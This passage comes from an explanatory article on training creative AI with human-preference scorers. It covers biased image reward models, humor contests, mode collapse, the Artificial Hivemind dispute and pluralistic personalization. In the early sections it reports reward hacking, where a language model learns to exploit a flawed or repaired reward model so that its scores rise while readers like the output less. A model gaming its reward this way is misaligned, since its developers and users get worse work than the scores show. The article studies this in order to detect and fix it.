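It is also unclear how much better the stories were for readers. GLM 5.2 named the faults and judged the stories for the benchmark, so part of the improvement may reflect its taste. Baldo and colleagues also tried the method on replies to counseling clients, where two other LLM judges confirmed the benefit. Neither experiment tested the finished model on human readers. Some of the penalties would also lower the scores of good fiction. One applied to stories that insert documents into the narrative, yet *Dracula* consists almost entirely of letters,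 diaries and newspaper cuttings.

Baldo and colleagues tried to use the list of faults to repair the reward model for counseling replies. They added about 15,000 comparisons favoring replies without those faults to the roughly 30,000 in the original training data. The reward model's accuracy on test comparisons barely changed, from 78.5 to 78.6 percent, and a language model trained with the new version learned to exploit it in mostly different ways from before.

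### What happens to people in pictures

An image scorer can inherit a bias from the people whose preferences it learns from. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, had 47 people rank sets of four faces. The participants believed that all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. The researchers compared only the real photographs in each set, so that flaws in the AI images couldn't affect the result. People tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, even when they were told to judge image quality, and the effect was stronger when they were told to rank by aesthetic preference.

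This could change which image generator wins a public contest. In simulated contests based on the same rankings, attractive AI faces finished 124 points ahead of less attractive real ones. On the usual scale for such contests, that lead means winning about 67 percent of comparisons.

Mannering and colleagues next edited 40 facial features one at a time to see which changed the scores given by five reward models trained on human preferences. Attractiveness correlated most strongly with the score for four of the five, including the widely used PickScore and HPSv2.1, but not for either of two comparison models that weren't trained on human preferences.

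Preferring attractive faces is a mistake when a reward model's score is supposed to measure how well a picture matches a request, though an advertiser may want a model that predicts which faces people like. Mannering and colleagues asked image generators for "a photo of an unattractive face" and then optimized the results for HPSv2.1's score. For one generator, PixArt-α, the pictures moved further from the request as the score rose. Their attractiveness, on an automated measure from 0 to 1, increased from 0.15 to 0.87.

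*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used the same optimization method to study sexualization and race. The method leaves the image generator unchanged and repeatedly adjusts the random noise it starts from to raise the score. Optimizing for PickScore increased the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe by 19 percentage points for images of women and 7 for images of men. The increase in visible skin was also 2.3 times as large for women as for men.

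To study race, the researchers started with pictures of people of different races, paired with prompts that didn't mention race, such as "a photo of a doctor". They measured perceived race by comparing each image with photographs of people who had reported their own race. After optimization for HPS, 89 percent of the people who had not looked White before now did. For another reward model, ImageReward, the figure was 76 percent. People who looked White at the start nearly always still did after optimization.

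The measure of race relied on CLIP, an image-recognition model that several of the reward models also build on, so it may have exaggerated some of the changes. But when Abdel Magid and colleagues compared matched pictures of people of different races, HPS and ImageReward also gave the White faces the highest scores on average, even for descriptions such as "dishonest". If these models were responding only to flattering associations with White people, an insulting description should have reversed the order, so they seem to prefer White faces whatever the prompt says.

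Mannering and colleagues estimated how attractive each face was, then adjusted its score until the two were nearly unrelated. The correlation fell from 0.33 to 0.09 for one combination of reward model and generator, and ended no higher than 0.11 for any of the 20 combinations they tried. But they measured this on images that had not been optimized for the adjusted score, and the counseling experiment showed that a corrected scorer can still fail once a model starts training on it.

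Removing one bias can also leave others in place. Of the five reward models, ImageReward had the weakest link with attractiveness, perhaps because its raters described each image and scored its quality before ranking it. A developer might have chosen it for that weak link, but it would still have made most non-White people look White.

### A humor contest that simple prompting tied

If optimizing for a flawed scorer adds little that people value, elaborate systems should struggle to beat simple ones when people vote. That happened in the MWAHAHA contest, where the organizers' baseline, a model with a simple prompt, tied for first place throughout. Castro and colleagues report that some systems generated many jokes and ranked them, and others used reinforcement learning. The teams' systems wrote jokes in English, Spanish and Chinese and captions for animated images. To prevent copying of old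 jokes, the organizers required each joke to include two words that rarely occur together or to relate to a news headline.

According to the MWAHAHA results page, systems shared a rank when the votes showed no statistically significant difference between them. If an elaborate system's true win rate against the baseline were 53 percent, showing that it was better would take more than 1,000 direct comparisons. The results therefore rule out a large, consistent advantage for elaborate methods, but not a small one.

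The rules also made a good scorer hard to build. SemEval gave the teams headlines and word pairs but no human judgments, so they couldn't train a scorer on the votes of the contest's own audience. They had to rely on LLM judges or on data from other audiences, and predictors of humor often lose much of their accuracy with a new audience. LLM judges' ratings of Japanese jokes had a correlation of only about 0.2 with people's ratings. With a scorer that weak, choosing the highest-rated of 50 candidates brings roughly a fifth of the improvement that a perfect scorer would.

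Ajayi and Mitra also found no benefit from further optimization when they tested versions of HumorGen, their joke-writing model, on 50 of the contest's headlines. The version trained only to imitate selected jokes scored 1,140. Adding direct preference optimization lowered the score to 1,135, and a version trained with reinforcement learning scored 1,090. An LLM judge gave these scores, so they may not match people's taste. But the same judge had selected the jokes used for training, which should have made it easier for optimization to raise the score.

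None of this shows that optimization is useless for humor. Google had already trained Gemini extensively, including on human preferences, before the organizers gave it their simple prompts. The contest compared a strong general model with other systems that often added their own selection or training, sometimes to different models. A clearer test would have people compare one language model's first joke with its best of 10 and its best of 50, as chosen by the same scorer.

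### Going back to people

That test is also the simplest defense against reward hacking. In the example of the self-praising jokes, a developer could ask people to rate 100 winners chosen from 10 candidates each and 100 chosen from 50. If ratings had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the difference between the two averages would have a margin of error of about 0.7. The developer could then detect the drop from 6.3 to 5.0 and would go back to 10 candidates, but couldn't tell whether 10 candidates are better than 4, since that difference is only 0.3. During reinforcement learning, the developer can run the same kind of check on saved versions of the model to decide when to stop.

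A developer can learn from such checks that something has gone wrong, but not how to fix the scorer. New human comparisons of the overrated jokes might help fix it. The failed repair in the counseling experiment doesn't rule this out, because it used no new human comparisons. A program chose the preferred replies using the list of faults and the old reward model's scores.

Human raters also can't catch a fault they like. Raters who favor attractive faces would approve of a generator that made everyone more attractive, including people who were meant to look plain. A developer could catch some of these cases by checking whether each picture matches its prompt before asking which one people prefer. To detect changes in race or clothing, a developer can compare the people in pictures made before and after optimization, which doesn't depend on anyone's taste.

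## Why optimizing for average approval favors bland work

A developer could correct every exploitable error in a reward model and still end up with jokes that nobody loves, because maximizing the average rating can favor bland work. This can happen even when the model predicts that average correctly, unlike reward hacking, in which people like the winning jokes less than the model predicted.

Suppose ten people rate four jokes from 1 to 5.

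| People | Joke A | Joke B | Joke C | Joke D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four people | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Two people | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Two people | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Two people | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 3 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

Joke A has the highest average rating, although eight of the ten people love some other joke. Giving each person their favorite would raise the average to 4.6, because eight people would get a joke they rate 5 and the other two would get joke A.

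A divisive joke can still have the highest average. Joke B would tie with A if it had five fans instead of four, and it would win with six. A loved work loses when it has too few fans to offset everyone else's lower ratings, which happens more often when people's tastes differ more. In the Vienna study, private taste mattered much more for abstract art than for faces. If ratings follow a bell curve, the study's figures imply that choosing the artwork with the highest average rating improves on a typical artwork by only about half as much as choosing the best one for each viewer. For faces, it improves by about 80 percent as much.

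A developer can recover much of the loss without knowing anyone's taste by offering each person two jokes to choose from. The best pair is B and C, the two jokes with the lowest average ratings. If all ten people read both, the rating each person gives their favorite averages 4.2, compared with 3.6 for A and D, the two jokes with the highest averages.

The winner can also depend on whether the developer asks people to rate each joke or to choose between two. Joke A has a higher average rating than joke D, but six of the ten people prefer D to A.

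### What comparisons add up to

Most reward models learn from comparisons, so they don't maximize the average rating either. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyzes what happens when people's tastes differ and the model has no information about who made each comparison. With unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks works by their average chance of beating the others, a rule voting theorists call the Borda count.

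If ties count as half a win, joke A wins 53 percent of its comparisons with the other three jokes, B and D win 50 percent, and C wins 47 percent. A comes first even though it loses to D head to head, so D would have come first if the developer had collected comparisons only between those two. The winner can depend on which other jokes are in the pool, even when the people and their tastes stay the same.

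Comparisons don't record strength of feeling, so B's fans would have no more influence if B were the funniest thing they had ever read. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that strong likes and dislikes tend to count for less as a result. They give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from richer families and would rather not read about grants for poorer students. Preference training would teach the chatbot to mention the grants less, even though the few users who need them need them badly. They add that giving extra weight to whoever feels most strongly could also be dangerous.

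No method can always recover the average rating from comparisons alone. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much this can lower the average rating of the outputs a method selects. They assume each person values each output between 0 and 1, and is more likely to pick the output they value more when the difference in value is larger. In the version below, someone who values one joke at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99 percent of the time.

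Suppose 20 percent of people value a surreal joke at 1 and ordinary jokes at 0, while everyone else values the surreal joke at 0 and ordinary jokes at 0.1. The fans nearly always choose the surreal joke, and the others choose it 38 percent of the time because their preference is weak. Overall, it wins half its comparisons, as an ordinary joke does. Even a billion such comparisons, one from each person, wouldn't reveal that the surreal joke's average value is 0.2, compared with 0.08 for an ordinary joke.

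Gölz and colleagues define a method's distortion as the best possible average approval divided by the average it achieves. At one assumed level of reliability in people's choices, no method that uses one comparison per person can guarantee more than about 40 percent of the best average. Standard preference training guarantees less, and its worst case gets far worse when developers add the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. These results come from worst cases the researchers constructed, so they don't measure how much real audiences lose.

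A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It searches for a mixture of outputs that no other output would beat more than half the time. Among the four jokes, A beats B, B beats D and D beats A, each by six votes to four, so the method would select each of those three a third of the time. The average rating would fall from 3 to 2.8, but the audience would get some variety.

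Siththaranjan and colleagues instead propose training the reward model to predict a spread of scores for each text. They used it to make a chatbot's scorer more cautious by judging each answer on the lowest scores it might plausibly deserve. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25 percent of the time, and the cautious version did so 13 percent of the time. The same caution would make comedy blander. Joke A would always win, because its lowest rating is 3 and every other joke's is 1. A comedy developer should instead look at the top of the spread, where B and C have their 5s.

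Picking a single winner also discards answers that people would have accepted. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 Malaysians judge three AI answers to each of 107 questions, with three people judging every answer. For 79 percent of the questions, a majority accepted at least two answers, so a developer who kept only the top one would lose at least one other acceptable answer. The researchers interpret this as evidence of several legitimate cultural viewpoints, but the figure doesn't show that. Participants accepted answers 65 percent of the time, and if they had done so at random, about 80 percent of the questions would still have had two or more acceptable answers.

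### Pretty pictures for people who asked for ugly ones

A reward model trained on human preferences can score a polished picture above an unpolished one even when the prompt explicitly asks for the unpolished style. In *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) collected 2,928 photographs with deliberate blur, grain, harsh exposure or other unpolished qualities. They had an image generator make a clean picture of each subject from a caption that left out the style. They then used one such reward model, HPSv3, to score both pictures against a caption that asked for the unpolished style. The clean pictures scored 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale that runs from roughly 0 to 15. The gap was 13.2 points for photographs that imitated damaged or aging film.

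The photographs were real and the clean pictures were AI-generated, so HPSv3 may partly have been rewarding the glossy look of AI images. But it also did badly when both pictures came from the same generator. Guo and colleagues rewrote 300 ordinary captions to ask for qualities that rating guidelines call bad, such as dim lighting or clashing colors, and generated images from both versions. In 38 percent of cases, HPSv3 picked the image that fit the rewritten caption. BLIP, an older model that matches images to text and isn't trained on preferences, did so in 97 percent. Since a small model could do the task, what HPSv3 had learned about attractive pictures probably got in the way. Another language model supplied the correct answers, though it agreed closely with people in a check.

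HPSv3's developers removed much of the disagreement from its training data. According to Guo and colleagues, raters had to agree with professional artists 80 percent of the time to qualify, and the developers kept only pairs for which their confidence in the raters' verdict was above 95 percent. This is a reasonable way to get clean data about what most people like, but it discards the cases in which some people like what others find ugly.

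Image generators trained on such scores have the same problem. DanceFlux, a version of the Flux generator trained partly on an earlier HPS model, was asked for the same unattractive qualities. About 64 percent of the time, its picture fit the request no better than the one it had made from the ordinary caption. It could draw happy faces on request but mostly failed at angry, sad and frightened ones. Flux Krea, which its developers tuned to their own team's taste, followed the unusual requests best of the Flux versions. That may be because it started from a less heavily trained model, so it isn't clear that tuning to one team's taste helped.

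Attractive pictures are arguably a sensible default for image generators, because most people want them. Guo and colleagues accept a default but object when it overrides what the user typed. Google's Nano Banana makes polished pictures by default and also followed the unusual requests much better than the other generators, so developers don't have to choose between making polished pictures and following instructions.

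### How training narrows what a model writes

In 2023, Jentzsch and Kersting asked ChatGPT for a joke 1,008 times, and 25 jokes made up more than 90 percent of its answers. That version of ChatGPT is long out of date, but this is still the best-known case of mode collapse, in which a model gives a few similar outputs when many different ones would work.

Optimizing for average approval can favor bland work even when the scores are accurate. Suppose a language model tells jokes A, B, C and D equally often, and is then trained by reinforcement learning on their true average ratings. With the drift penalty's weight, β, set to 0.1, the model that best meets the training objective tells A 85 percent of the time, D 12 percent, and B and C less than 2 percent each. A gap of 0.4 points on a five-point scale has almost eliminated the two jokes that people love. With β at 1, A's share would be only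 32 percent, but training would also do less to remove bad jokes.

Raters' preference for familiar text can narrow the range further. Zhang, Yu and colleagues, in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), argue that people tend to prefer wording that is easy to process because they have seen it before, and found signs of this in preference data. Suppose a model tells one joke 60 percent of the time and an equally funny one 40 percent, and the reward model adds a small familiarity bonus equal to 0.4 times the logarithm of each joke's original probability. With β at 0.1, training raises the first joke's share from 60 to 88 percent.

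This bonus may not be an error, because people may enjoy familiar jokes more. But each rater judges only one or two jokes at a time. Nobody is asked how it feels to get the same joke two days in a row, or to get one that a million other people also got, so the ratings contain no signal that would train a reward model to penalize repetition.

Bland writing probably also comes from the text a model learns from before preference training. If most of the writing about time in that text compares it to a river, the model will start out doing so too. But *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, a 2026 survey of research on output diversity, describes an experiment in which people doing the same task wrote less varied essays with a model trained to follow instructions than with one that had only learned to continue text. This suggests that the later training matters.

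### The Artificial Hivemind and its critics

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reported that different models give similar answers, which makes repetition within a single model more of a worry. The researchers collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, concentrating on 25 leading models. To compare two answers, they used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers, and measured how closely the two lists pointed in the same direction. Two texts score 1 if their lists point in exactly the same direction, and unrelated texts score near 0.

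Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success. The study's most famous example was a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues reported that 1,250 answers formed just two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

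They also tested whether automated scorers agree with people about such answers, using 31,250 judgments with 25 people judging each item. Reward models and LLM judges matched the average human rating less closely when the answers were of similar quality or when people disagreed about them. Some of this would happen with any scorer, because correlations shrink when the items are nearly equal, just as height predicts basketball skill less well among professionals than in the general public. The result therefore doesn't prove that the scorers are especially weak on contested answers.

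In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues disputed the clusters, the baseline and the conclusion about remedies. They collected 750 time metaphors from 15 newer models and had a language model label what each compared time to. A river appeared in 81 percent of the answers, and other comparisons included sculptors, pickpockets and glaciers. Rivers appeared in 90 percent of 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues shared with them, and weaving in only 3 percent.

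The description of two clusters was therefore wrong, and it overstated how varied the models' metaphors were. One common metaphor with a few rare others is less varied than two equally common ones. But Schaeffer and colleagues also tried 11 other topics and found that time was among the least varied, so the example exaggerates how repetitive models are in general.

Schaeffer and colleagues' objection to the baseline is more damaging. Jiang and colleagues had compared their similarity scores with those of answers to unrelated requests, which average between 0.1 and 0.2. But two answers to the same request share a subject and usually a format, so they would score much higher even if they shared nothing else. Schaeffer and colleagues measured pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and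 20 to 32 percent scored above 0.8. A score of 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two answers express the same idea. Still, Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so sharing a request does not explain all of their similarity.

Neither study could show whether people's answers would be any more varied, because neither had human answers to compare. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online but suspected that most came from AI. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, October 2026) instead used answers that volunteers had already written for an open dataset, and compared them with answers from 23 openly available models to the same 390 prompts in 13 languages.

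| Who wrote the two answers | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| The same model, asked twice | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

The fairest comparison is between different models and different people, where the gap is 0.093. The gap between one model and different people is twice as large, but one person asked 50 times might also repeat themselves. Davey and colleagues argue that the larger gap still matters because people hear from many other people but may consult only one model. The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, but cutting all the answers to 500 characters hardly changed the results for a single model. Each prompt had only about three human answers, so the figures for any one prompt are rough, but the average over 390 prompts is more dependable.

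Thennal and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, found the same thing in fiction. They compared stories by ten models with stories people posted on a Reddit writing forum, using human judges and automatic methods to decide which plots were most alike. The models' stories were more alike than the human stories. The most advanced models converged on a generic story that was close to many individual human stories, but their stories as a group lacked the range of the human collection.

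After the reanalysis, it still seems that models are more alike than people are, and that using several models adds less variety than one might expect. The evidence no longer supports the claim that their answers converge on one or two ideas on most topics. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how large the difference between models and people is for jokes or poems.

### Measuring variety

Part of the dispute comes from the measures, each of which can mistake something else for a difference in ideas.

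| Measure | How it works | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | Compares the numerical summaries of two texts | A shared subject or format makes different ideas look alike |
| Word or letter overlap | Counts the short strings of characters that two texts share | A paraphrase of the same joke looks new |
| Number of ideas | People or a model sort the answers by their main idea | The count depends on how finely the sorter divides ideas |

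Simply counting ideas gives too much credit to rare ones. If a model compares time to a river 85 percent of the time and to a thief, a train and a candle 5 percent each, it has used four metaphors, but most people will only ever see the river. Researchers therefore often calculate an effective number:

effective number = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Here p is each idea's share of the answers. Four equally common metaphors have an effective number of 4. The lopsided set has an effective number of 1.8, so it is slightly less varied than two equally common metaphors.

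None of these measures accounts for the quality of the answers. The smallest models in Davey and colleagues' study looked very diverse in Japanese and Basque because they were writing gibberish. A better test for jokes would be to show each reader five outputs and record the rating of their favorite. Five copies of joke A would score 3, as would joke A plus four pieces of gibberish, while a set that included A, B and C would score 4.6.

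### What it costs to get variety back

The simplest remedy is to ask the model for variety. Jiang and colleagues had tried a word-sampling method meant to increase variety, found that it barely helped, and concluded that developers needed to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues objected that the failure of one sampling method doesn't show whether prompts would work. They tested five rewordings of the metaphor request, including one in which they told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five made the answers more varied, as measured by the embedding model. Among answers that could be sorted by idea, the share using the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent with the strongest rewordings.

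That is a real improvement, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. The rewordings also raised the share of answers that the sorting model couldn't classify from 20 percent to about 40 percent. Those answers might have been original or merely obscure, and no one rated their quality. Thennal and Hatzel found that telling models what to avoid, or making their word choices more random, did little to vary their stories. *IDEAFix* (2026), a study of prompts for creative problem-solving, reports that better prompts made individual ideas more novel, but the models' ideas remained similar to one another. Prompts may change a text's surface details more easily than its underlying idea.

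Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed verbalized sampling in the same paper as their explanation of mode collapse. The user asks for several responses and the probability of each, such as five jokes about coffee. A model asked for one joke tends to give its most typical one, but a typical answer to a request for a range of jokes has to include several. The researchers report that creative writing produced this way was 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as writing from direct requests, with no loss of factual accuracy or safety. Someone still has to choose among the five jokes, and if an LLM judge does it, its preferences may narrow the range again.

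Developers can also change how a model is trained. In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) gave more weight to a preferred story the more it differed from others written for the same prompt, so good but unusual stories had more influence on the model. A fairly small model trained this way produced stories about as diverse as a collection written by humans. The researchers reported that their quality was close to GPT-4o's and that the added diversity reduced it only slightly. Users don't need to write clever prompts to benefit from this method, but usually only a model's developer can apply it.

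If a model tells only its highest-rated joke, adding others will probably lower its average rating. Telling jokes A, B, C and D equally often would lower the average from 3 to 2.75. An app that sends everyone one joke a day would get little in return for that drop on any single day. But if readers can see all four jokes and keep the one they like best, the jokes they keep have an average rating of 4.6, the same as if the app had known each person's favorite from the start.

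## Serving people whose tastes differ

An app that shows four jokes at once can let readers choose among them. A voice assistant has time for only one joke and a greeting card has room for only one verse, so their makers must decide what each person gets. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways for an AI system to reflect differences among people, called Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism.

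### One request, three aims

Suppose 50 percent of an app's users prefer puns, 30 percent prefer surreal jokes and 20 percent prefer dark ones. One of them asks for a joke about airports. An Overton pluralistic system presents the whole range of reasonable answers, so the user gets a pun, a surreal joke and a dark joke. (The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable.) A steerable system follows a taste that someone specifies, so a user who adds "I like dark humor" gets a dark joke. A distributional system gives each answer as often as the population would choose it. Out of 1,000 identical requests, it would answer about 500 with puns, 300 with surreal jokes and 200 with dark ones.

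| System | What users get | Users who get their favorite kind |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular kind for everyone | A pun | 50% |
| Overton | One joke of each kind | 100%, after reading three jokes |
| Steerable | The kind they ask for | 100% of those who ask for their favorite |
| Distributional | A random kind, in the population's proportions | 38% |

The distributional system matches the population perfectly but pleases fewer people than a system that tells everyone a pun. Pun fans get a pun half the time and fans of dark jokes get a dark one a fifth of the time, so the share of satisfied users is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², or 38 percent, compared with 50 percent when everyone gets a pun. Distributional pluralism is more useful for simulating an audience, for example when a comedian wants to know how a crowd would split.

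A perfect overall match can also hide large errors. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an example with two equally large groups that can be adapted to jokes. If 80 percent of younger users and 20 percent of older users prefer surreal jokes to puns, the overall figure is 50 percent. A system that reversed the two groups' tastes would still match that figure.

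A steerable system can fail at the other two aims. It might tell excellent dark jokes on request but default to puns, so users who don't state a taste never see other kinds of humor.

Overton pluralism requires someone to decide which answers are reasonable. In the Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues, an average of 2.2 of the three answers to each question won majority acceptance, so a majority threshold would have excluded little. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to give several viewpoints, whereas an earlier system used a separate model for each community and another to merge their answers. Opinions are easier to combine than jokes. A merged answer about housing policy can cover three views fairly, but merging a pun, a surreal joke and a dark joke would produce a different joke instead of preserving all three.

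Researchers disagree about whether personalization counts as steerable pluralism. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) includes it because the system follows one user's values. Wu and Bodhwani treat it separately because accurately predicting one person's taste doesn't show that a system represents a population.

### Asking people what they like

Asking people is the easiest way to learn their tastes, but they can't put everything they like into words. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much people leave out. They collected 2.8 million texts, including jokes and short stories, with 317 million judgments such as votes, prizes and editors' selections. They trained one model on the texts and another only on each text's scores on criteria that a program could check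 or a language model could apply from a written description.

The written criteria captured at least 85 percent of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61 to 85 percent in humor, fiction and peer review. The gap was especially large for fiction and peer review. The criteria tended to fall short when a work was novel, clearly written or surprising. The researchers grouped personal preference with noise, so these figures describe shared taste and don't show how well people can put their individual tastes into words.

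In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) tested how well readers' descriptions of themselves predict their choices. They paid 60 people to answer 34 questions about themselves as readers and then choose one passage from each of 100 pairs. The passages were 150 words long and came from novels, poems, online stories and AI writing. OpenAI's o4-mini predicted a reader's choices correctly 61 percent of the time when given the reader's questionnaire, about 56 percent when given five random examples of the reader's choices instead, and 59 percent when given both. A questionnaire is therefore a reasonable start, though 61 percent is not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

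### A predictor for each group

A developer can learn more from what people choose, starting with groups of people who choose alike. The developer sorts raters by their past choices, trains a separate taste predictor on each group's judgments, and assigns each new user to the group whose predictor best predicts the user's first few choices. Suppose two groups are equally large and a new user makes five choices. If one group's predictor gave each choice a 70 percent chance and the other's gave each 40 percent, the odds that the user belongs to the first group are (0.7/0.4)⁵, or about 16 to 1.

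Researchers have found such groups in the audiences for several kinds of creative work. The seven groups of joke voters on Oogiri Sogo are one example. In *Humor in Word Embeddings* (2019), a few ratings of single words were enough to sort people into five groups, some of which differed significantly in age or gender. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) trained a predictor for each reader of a set of stories and grouped the predictors. The two groups largely matched readers' expertise, although the grouping used no information about it.

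Grouping works less well for people with unusual tastes. Chung and colleagues' 60 readers formed ten groups, but four of these had only six people in total. One group was a single reader with an exceptionally strong liking for dialogue. A developer has to either put such readers in a group that doesn't suit them or train a predictor on very little data.

Finding groups also doesn't prove that using them improves predictions, and Prolific's hidden preference groups didn't improve them for chatbot answers. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, got a clear gain with survey questions. They asked Llama 3.1 70B to predict the most common answer in each of several countries. It was right 71 percent of the time when the prompt included examples of that country's real answers, about seven or eight points better than without them. The examples worked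 just as well when a model inferred the answers by searching for the most mutually consistent set. Accuracy did not improve significantly for Nigeria or Russia, and it fell for Brazil. Countries also have labels and published surveys, which groups of people who like the same jokes usually lack.

### A predictor for each person

A single shared score can cancel out opposite tastes. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers formal answers and another who prefers casual ones. One solution is to describe every person by a few shared dimensions of taste. *PAL* (2024) does this by treating each user as a weighted mixture of prototypes, which are typical patterns of taste that a program learns from everyone's choices. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized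 Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes the method as scoring a work for a user with a dot product, which multiplies the matching entries in two lists of numbers, one for the user and one for the work, and adds the results.

Suppose the two dimensions are wordplay and darkness. One prototype is (2, 0), for people who care only about wordplay, and the other is (0, 2), for people who care only about darkness. Ana's taste is 75 percent the first prototype and 25 percent the second, which gives (1.5, 0.5). Ben's is the reverse, (0.5, 1.5). Joke A scores 0.9 on wordplay and 0.1 on darkness, and joke B scores 0.2 and 0.8.

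| Taste | Score for joke A | Score for joke B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (1.5, 0.5) | 1.35 + 0.05 = 1.4 | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 | 67% |
| Ben (0.5, 1.5) | 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.6 | 0.1 + 1.2 = 1.3 | 33% |
| Average of the two (1, 1) | 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0 | 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0 | 50% |

The last column comes from the Bradley–Terry formula. A predictor based only on the average taste would do no better than chance at choosing between these jokes. The two weights add up to 1, so the system needs to learn only one number about each new user and can start with few ratings. But no mixture of these prototypes gives wordplay a negative number, so the system can't represent someone who hates puns unless it adds another prototype.

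The benefits of personalization need careful checking. *PAL* predicted people's choices between AI-generated pictures in the Pick-a-Pic dataset better than PickScore, a standard reward model for images. But *PAL* still beat PickScore when it used a single prototype, which gives every user the same taste, so its advantage didn't depend on personalization.

Two simple checks can expose this problem. The first is to withhold the information about the user. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), reward models without that information still picked the answer that supposedly suited a particular user 70 to 75 percent of the time. Much of what looked personal was a shared liking for clear and practical answers. The second check is to swap users. The systems in one test in *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) had learned almost nothing useful about individuals, since giving each user someone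 else's fitted taste changed the quality of the selected texts by at most 0.0008 on ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a text's wording matches a reference.

### How many ratings a new user must give

Suppose a developer wants to estimate how much a person likes dark jokes. Assume that this liking varies across people with a variance of 1, and that a single rating has an error variance of 4. Predicting the public's average for everyone gives an average squared error of 1. Using the mean of a person's own n ratings gives an error of 4/n, which is below 1 only with more than four ratings. Chung and colleagues used 13 qualities to describe their readers' choices. If each were a separate dimension of taste, a person would have to give more than 52 ratings, spread evenly among the dimensions, before their own ratings predicted their taste better than the public's average did.

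Blending the person's own mean with the public's avoids the early losses. In this example, the best blend gives the person's mean a weight of n/(n+4) after n ratings. If someone's first four ratings of dark jokes average two points above the public's, the system predicts one point above. By then, the average squared error has fallen by half. With this blend, personalization helps a little from the first rating, but the developer has to know roughly how large the errors and differences in taste are.

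Chung and colleagues trained a separate model for each reader on 90 of that reader's choices, tested it on the other ten, and repeated this with different sets of ten. They report that the models predicted readers' choices correctly 75.8 percent of the time, and about 70 percent of the time after training on only 15 choices. By that result, 15 choices would be enough for useful personalization.

The figures are probably too high, because the researchers tested each model after every one of ten rounds of training and reported the best result. If they picked the best round separately for each set of ten choices, a model that made new random guesses every round would have averaged about 74 percent. Real models change less between rounds, so their scores would be inflated less, but the effect could still account for much of the apparent success. It also makes the scores harder to compare with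 the 67.7 percent scored by a model of the majority's taste. Each of that model's tests had about 200 pairs, so choosing the best round would have raised its score much less.

A simpler model, whose score was not picked from its best round, was right about 62 percent of the time after training on 90 of a reader's choices. Another model was right 63 percent of the time for new readers, using only their questionnaires and training data from other people. On this evidence, training on 90 of a reader's choices may be no more accurate than predicting from a questionnaire and other people's data.

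Results for pictures are more encouraging. Hayashi and colleagues' predictions for art improved noticeably with 100 ratings from each person. A developer will probably need dozens of ratings per user for a clear benefit, and should test the system with 0, 15, 50 and 100. Choosing the questions well should reduce the number needed, since Mahbub and colleagues found that asking people the questions a model was least certain about improved its predictions more than asking the same number of arbitrary questions.

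### Choosing whose taste counts

A system that produces one result for many people has to combine their tastes. Jury learning lets the designer decide whose tastes to combine. The developer trains a model to predict how each rater in a dataset would judge a new work. The designer then chooses a jury from these raters, and the system combines their predicted ratings. Each juror is a simulation of a particular person, whereas the jurors in a model jury are general-purpose language models.

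Suppose 80 percent of the raters in a dataset are fans of puns and 20 percent are fans of surreal humor. The pun fans would give a certain pun a 4 and a certain surreal joke a 2, while the surreal humor fans would give the pun a 2 and the surreal joke a 5. Averaged across the dataset, the pun wins by 3.6 to 2.6. A comedy site whose audience is evenly split could choose a jury with equal numbers of each group, and the surreal joke would then win by 3.5 to 3.

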